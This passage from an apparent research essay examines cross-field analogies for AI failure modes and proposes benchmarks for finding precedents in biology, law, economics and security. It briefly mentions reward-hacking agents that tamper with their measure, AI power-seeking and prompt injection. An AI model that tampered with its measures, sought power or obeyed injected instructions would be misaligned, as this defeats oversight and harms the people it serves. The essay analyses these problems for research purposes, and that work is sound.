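Biologists have studied conflicts between parts and wholes for decades. One puzzle is how genes survive if they help the group but burden the individuals that carry them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment on this puzzle using Aevol, which simulates organisms with genes made of DNA-like letters.

The organisms could release a molecule that helped all their neighbours. The researchers first made producing it only a small burden, and the organisms evolved to release it. Then the researchers increased the burden. Most populations soon lost the genes for the molecule, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated this second stage. In those populations, the genes often overlapped with others the organism needed to live. The same letters encoded both, read in different ways, so a mutation that stopped production was likely to harm the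 organism.

The counterpart in AI may be a careful habit that slows a model down, such as checking its work. Further training that rewards speed corresponds to the heavier burden, a skill the model needs for its task to the essential gene, and shared weights to the shared letters. The causal claim is that a burdensome behaviour lasts longer when any change that removes it also damages something useful.

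This claim could fail for neural networks. Two genes that share the same DNA letters are hard to separate through random mutation, but gradient descent calculates how each of many weights affects the score, so it may find a combination of small changes that removes the habit and leaves the skill intact. A researcher could test this by teaching the same habit to two models, making the habit share more of the network with a useful skill in one of them, and then training both for speed. Until someone does, the biological experiment only provides a hypothesis, and developers should not rely on it to protect safe behaviour.

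The discovery also shows how chance can connect two fields. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, found the overlapping genes by reading the genomes himself and thought they were probably a quirk of the program. Colleagues at a lab meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature. Biologists still do not fully understand how selection affects them.

Another argument from biology concerns power. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper on natural selection and advanced AI, notes that intelligent aliens might want to dominate others because they too may have evolved by natural selection. This argument links competition for survival to a desire for resources. An AI system has no such evolutionary history, so the argument applies to it only if its training or use rewards similar behaviour. Someone who fears power-seeking for another reason, such as that resources are useful for almost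 any goal, does not need the comparison with aliens.

### What a bad match can do

One danger of an analogy is that its conclusion can seem as certain as the case it came from. Nobody doubts that people use contraception, and this can make a forecast about AI seem better established than it is. The comparison with evolution began as an illustration with a warning attached. A popular book now relies on it for much of its argument, although the main differences between the two cases have been in print since 2019.

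Public authorities face the same danger. Boeing cited a military tanker's record in support of the 737 MAX, but that record supported the new aircraft only where the two versions were alike.

A bad match can also suggest the wrong remedy. Pope imagines a company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Another manufacturer that studied the crash records might put armour between the driver and the wheels but leave the fuel tank unprotected. A real example is the comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection, which encourages developers to look for a complete fix instead of limiting the agent's permissions.

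Courts have long experience in deciding which differences matter. In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer responsible when a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer made a customer ill. The company could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how judges later extended this principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Although a lift is, on the surface, much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer, they did not apply the principle to a workman injured by a faulty crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

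A court or legislature deciding who should pay for harm done by an AI agent could ask the same question. A user who can read every step before approving it is more like the workman, and one who sees only the result is more like the customer. The comparison would help less where users can inspect an agent's work but can't realistically understand it. Bainbridge's account of plant operators suggests that such cases will be common.

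The third danger is that people stop looking for other explanations. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light atoms gave off for patterns like musical harmonics. The comparison guided research for years, but the correct explanation, which came from quantum mechanics, was entirely different. The historian Nancy Stepan warned that a misleading analogy can also sustain itself by leading researchers to "construct… data that conform to it". Someone studying reward hacking who has settled on Kerr's insurance company as the model might record only cases in which a measure left something out, and overlook agents that tamper with the measure.

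Rejecting an analogy can also close a question too early. Yudkowsky criticised AI researchers who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it resembled a brain, calling this "science by voodoo doll". He was right that the resemblance guaranteed nothing, but neural networks later became the basis of the most capable AI systems. Similarly, the faults in the comparison with evolution do not show that AI systems will have the goals their developers intend.

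## Testing whether a search finds what it should

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a search finds precedents in other fields for AI failure modes, though one may exist under a name that alignment researchers would not think to search for. In *Unintentional AI safety research*, ghostwheel knew of no systematic effort to mine technical papers for safety findings.

The closest test on AI failures, *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), searches only the AI Incident Database, a collection of news stories and other accounts of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Given a new report, the system has to find the incident it describes among those already recorded. Neural networks that embed whole sentences did better than every other method tried. But two reports of the same incident usually name the same company and place, whereas the boat-racing agent and the insurance clerk share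 no such details.

Both Jung et al. and Kulikowski tested searches across fields, but on research problems and computations rather than failures. A trial on failures could borrow from both designs and from thirty years of tests in literature-based discovery.

### Repeating old discoveries

The usual test of a discovery system is whether it can rediscover one of Swanson's findings. The tester supplies only papers published before the discovery, enters one of the two linked terms, such as migraine, and checks whether the system returns the other, in this case magnesium. *LION LBD*, which describes a system for cancer research, suggests using the rank of the expected answer as a score. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* traces the practice to the 1990s, and *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* found that it was by far the most common form of evaluation.

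A search can be tested on whether it repeats known discoveries, but few are available. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* collected seven. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, compares such tests to a clinical study with only a few patients. Developers also know the answer in advance, as in the magnesium searches described earlier.

A system can pass a test for the wrong reason. In *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, Preiss and Stevenson (2017) tried to repeat the same seven discoveries. One version of their system linked Raynaud's with fish oil, but only through the terms "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Their filters rightly removed both terms, and the system then failed the best-known test in its field. Blood viscosity, the link Swanson had used, appeared only when they allowed chains with two middle terms.

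The developers of LION LBD thought Swanson's discoveries were too few and too dated, so they began a new collection with 50 candidates from journals published between 2006 and 2016.

### Predicting later links

Time-slicing provides many more test cases. The tester picks a date, gives the system only earlier papers, and scores its proposals against links that first appear in later ones. The test of materials for turning heat into electricity, described earlier, worked this way.

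Preiss and Stevenson generated links from medical papers published up to the end of 2005 and compared them with 1,193,495 new links from 2006 to 2015. Their best single-step setting proposed about 131 million links, of which 213,193 appeared later, giving a precision of 0.16% and a recall of 18%. The precision figure may understate how many proposals were correct, because some of the others may be true but still undiscovered, or too obvious for anyone to publish.

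The test can also overrate a system. In its usual form, two terms count as a discovery if they first appear together after the chosen date. Moreau points out that most such pairs mean little. Ebola virus and professional burnout appear together in the medical literature, as do Alzheimer's disease and "elderly". A high score may therefore show only that a system is good at predicting which words authors will use together.

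A time-slice test for precedents could hide all alignment papers after some date and count how many outside papers a search finds that alignment researchers later cited. The benchmark of Jung and colleagues is similar. Its candidates were all published before the query paper, and the right answer is one that the query paper cites and whose idea it uses. A language model removed uncited candidates that would also have helped, so finding such papers neither raises nor lowers a search's score. The benchmark therefore can't measure how well a search finds overlooked precedents, which are what an alignment researcher most wants.

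### Old ideas under new names

Psychologists can measure their version of the vocabulary problem. A personality questionnaire consists of scales, each a group of statements meant to measure one trait. Psychologists call it a jangle fallacy when two scales with different names measure the same thing, and a jingle fallacy when scales with similar names measure different things. "Polysemanticity" and "entanglement" resemble a jangle fallacy, while the several meanings of "capability" in AI and computer security resemble a jingle fallacy.

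In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) looked for both jingle and jangle fallacies among 459 scales with 4,452 statements. They embedded each statement, averaged the embeddings within each scale to represent it, and embedded the scale names separately. They treated two scales as a jangle candidate if their statements were very similar and their names very different.

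They had to choose cutoffs for treating two scales as measuring the same trait or different ones. If the scales covered 100 traits equally, about 1% of pairs would measure the same trait, so they treated the most similar 1% as the same. If the scales covered only five traits equally, 80% of pairs would measure different traits, so they treated the least similar 80% as different. This approach, which they call "arbitrary but principled", produced 340 jingle candidates and 164 jangle candidates. Other cutoffs would have produced different totals.

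Most of the jangle candidates were not hard to spot, because the paired scales shared an average of 3.8 statements and only seven pairs shared none. One pair with little overlap was a "happiness" scale with the statement "feel comfortable with myself" and a "forcefulness" scale with "am very pleased with myself". The seven pairs with no shared statements are the closest to a search for precedents, where the wording differs throughout.

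Researchers could also check the embeddings against people's answers. For scales outside the model's training data, the predicted correlations between scales correlated with the observed ones at 0.63 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. No similar data exist on whether two failure modes are the same, so a trial would need human judges.

*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) asked 13 experts to look for unacknowledged sources in 50 research proposals and papers written by AI. The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 copied an earlier method or borrowed heavily from a few papers, and the researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed 12 of these (24% of the 50). One proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to a "weighted adjacency matrix" in its source. Experts in a previous study had read the same proposal without noticing the overlap, but they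 were rating its novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source.

To test automatic plagiarism checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o reword 480 published papers as new proposals. The table shows how often two language models detected the copying.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source, side by side | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of an academic database | 51.3% | 68.5% |
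| Its memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised the source when given it, so the main difficulty was finding it. On a sample of 36 proposals, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected nothing. These systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. But the reworded proposals stayed in the same field as their sources, which makes those sources easier to find than precedents from other fields. Every proposal also had a source, so the test could not measure false alarms.

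### A feasible trial

A trial for failure modes could start with already documented pairs of an AI failure mode and its precedent in another field. The table gives four examples, each with a decoy that would share words with a neutral description of the problem but lack the problem's structure.

| AI problem | Year of the AI work | Target | Possible decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward misspecification | 2016 | Holmstrom and Milgrom on multitask work (1991) | A study of piece rates where the count captures everything the employer wants |
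| Adversarial examples | 2013 | Lowd and Meek on getting spam past filters (2005) | A study of how random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy |
| AI debate | 2018 | Prakken on persuasion dialogues (2006) | A study of how televised debates affect voters |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Hardy on the confused deputy (1988) | A report of a program that deletes files because of its own bug |

For each problem, the library would contain only work published before the AI paper. Someone who knows that paper but not the target would write the description without the field's terms or the names of methods. Jung and colleagues gave a language model the sentences that cited the right paper, with the citation hidden, and had it write the queries. Those sentences may contain hints that a researcher with a new problem would not have.

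Their choice of decoys is worth copying. Each query had 50 candidates on the query paper's own topics, 50 that shared a topic only with the right answer, and 50 others. Removing the first group hardly helped. The best retriever still did only 3.6 times as well as chance, compared with 8.5 times for the language-model reranker. A search also needs to be tested on the whole library, not just on a prepared list.

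The trial could compare keyword search, neutral descriptions of both query and library, a language-model agent and a random selection. It should also include an embedding model trained for the purpose. Jung and colleagues trained three models on 10,573 pairs of problems and useful papers from other topics. After training, the best model put the right paper in its first ten results for 70% of queries, up from 25%. Two smaller models improved even on broad areas of science that the researchers had left out of the training data, which suggests this kind of training might also help with AI failures.

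Judges from both fields would then read the results in random order, without knowing which system had found them, and apply the three tests for a precedent. They should see the relevant passages, not just the abstracts, and expect both good and bad matches. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to presume copying, which probably made them more thorough but also more suspicious. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's score by two points or more on a five-point scale.

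If judges also assessed results other than the known targets, the trial could count precedents that nobody had documented. The work is manageable, since 20 problems with ten results from each of three systems would give at most 600 results. If three judges each spent ten minutes on every result, they would need 300 hours in total.

Twenty problems would give only a rough estimate of recall. If a search found 12 of the 20 targets, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be 36% to 81%. If it found 60 of 100, the interval would be 50% to 70%. The documented pairs are also the ones that people managed to connect, so a search would probably do worse on pairs that nobody has connected yet.

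A public collection of pairs would let other teams repeat the trial. Kastrin and colleagues released test data and worked examples for literature-based discovery because missing data made earlier results hard to reproduce. Moreau recommends competitions in which the organisers supply the data and the scoring method.

### What the model has already read

A language model can still draw on later papers from its training data after they are removed from the library. In 2019, Kovařík and Carey connected AI debate with Prakken's work. A model trained since then may suggest Prakken because their paper was in its training data, in which case the suggestion would not show that the model could have made the connection itself.

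This problem was simpler for older discovery systems. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* tested whether a program could link the hormone somatomedin C with arginine after removing 27 abstracts that mentioned both. Removing them was enough because the program took its links from the library of abstracts.

When a language model does the searching, a tester can first describe the problem without providing a library and see whether the model names the target paper. If it does, finding that paper in the library shows little about the search. If it does not, its training may still help, since it might pick out a paper from its training data that it could not name unprompted. Keyword search is a useful comparison only if no language model wrote the problem descriptions, because a model trained on the target paper could include that paper's vocabulary in them.

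The cleanest test would use unpublished pairs, each matching an AI failure mode with a precedent from another field. Economists or safety engineers could each supply a precedent that they believe nobody has linked to AI, and the organisers could keep the pairs private until the test. Each set would work only once, because publishing the results would put the links into later training data.

### How many results would be right

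A reranker that rarely makes mistakes can still return mostly wrong papers, because precedents are so rare. In the earlier example, a filter that wrongly accepted 2% of unsuitable papers let through about 20 from a list of 1,000. Suppose five precedents exist for a problem, three of them reach the list, and the filter keeps 90% of those. On average it returns 2.7 precedents, so its precision is

2.7 / (2.7 + 20) = 12%

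| Unsuitable papers accepted | Precedents kept | False matches kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 | 20 | 12% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 10 | 21% |
| 0.2% | 2.7 | 2 | 57% |

Keeping all three precedents instead of 90% of them would raise the precision in the first row to only 13%. Reducing false matches would raise it far more. If no precedent exists, the first filter still returns about 20 papers, and some of them will probably look convincing.

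Small tests can't show whether a filter is good enough. The language-model judges that Kulikowski used accepted none of 30 random pairs, but a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of pairs would still make no mistakes on 30 pairs about 4% of the time. On a list of 1,000, that judge would let through about 100 false matches. Random pairs are also easier to reject than the near-misses that a search returns. A trial with 20 problems and 150 decoys for each would have 3,000 decoys, enough to tell a 2% error rate (about 60 mistakes) from a 0.2% rate (about six).

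If two filters with the same error rates made mistakes independently, adding the second would reduce the false matches from 20 to 0.4 and keep 2.4 precedents, for a precision of 86%. But two language models may both misclassify passages with the same misleading wording, much as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

### When a search finds nothing

A search may return nothing because no precedent exists. But the library may also lack the paper, the description may not match the paper's wording, the paper may have ranked too low, or the filter may have rejected it. An empty result is stronger evidence that no precedent exists when the search more often finds precedents that do exist.

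In the example above, three of the five precedents reached the list and the filter kept 90% of those, so the chance of finding any particular one is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a problem has one precedent or none. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a precedent exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.46) / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5) = 32%

which is still too high to call the problem new. With a search that finds only 10% of precedents, the probability would fall only to 47%.

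If five precedents exist and a search has a 0.46 chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all five is higher than 0.46⁵, or 2%, because one poor description can hide them all. Searching again with a different description, or in another library, is more informative than repeating the same search. Even in mathematics, where the questions are exact, a search of the Erdős problems apparently missed several published solutions.

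A researcher can check for some of these faults by adding known precedents to the library and seeing how many the search finds. If the search misses Kerr's article when the query describes an employer who rewards the wrong thing, then finding nothing on another problem is weak evidence that no precedent exists. Anyone who reports finding no precedent should give this recovery rate, along with the library, its dates, the queries and how many results someone read.
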